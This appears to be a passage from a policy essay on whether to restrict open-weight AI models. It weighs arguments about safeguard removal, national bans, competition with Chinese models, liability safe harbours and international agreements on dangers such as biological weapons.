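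His argument for banning models that fail is weaker. He answers the objection that users can strip an open model's safeguards by saying that they can get around a closed model's too. But a closed model's developer can detect the attempt and respond, whereas an open model's developer can't restore safeguards that users have removed from their copies. He also compares a ban with laws against guns and child abuse images, which reduce harm even though criminals break them. A ban could keep a dangerous model away from ordinary businesses and casual users. But the attackers who matter most in biology or cybersecurity are the most willing to look for a copy elsewhere, and they need only one.

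Opponents of restriction worry that foreign models would replace American ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour that would shield developers from legal liability. Lawmakers could make that protection depend on tests of altered models, which would reward developers for work that most now skip.

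In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Good American models might draw businesses away from models built with less care. They would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the most capable model with the weakest protection, whoever made it.

Any national ban on open release would have limited effect, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A law that stopped only American developers from publishing would reduce defenders' alternatives without changing the best option available to attackers. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but it can't stop a developer in Beijing from putting files online. UK AISI calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research" but also warns that they can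 spread harmful abilities rapidly and irreversibly. The best argument for common rules is that this spread crosses borders, which also makes the rules hard to enforce.

MacCarthy hopes for an agreement with China on narrow, technical dangers such as biological weapons, and thinks the United States would have more influence if every model had to pass American safety tests to enter the American market. Such a requirement would give the United States some leverage over Moonshot, whose licence for Kimi K3 lets it charge large cloud companies that resell the model. It would give less leverage over a developer that releases its weights for free and earns nothing from American users such as Airbnb and DoorDash.
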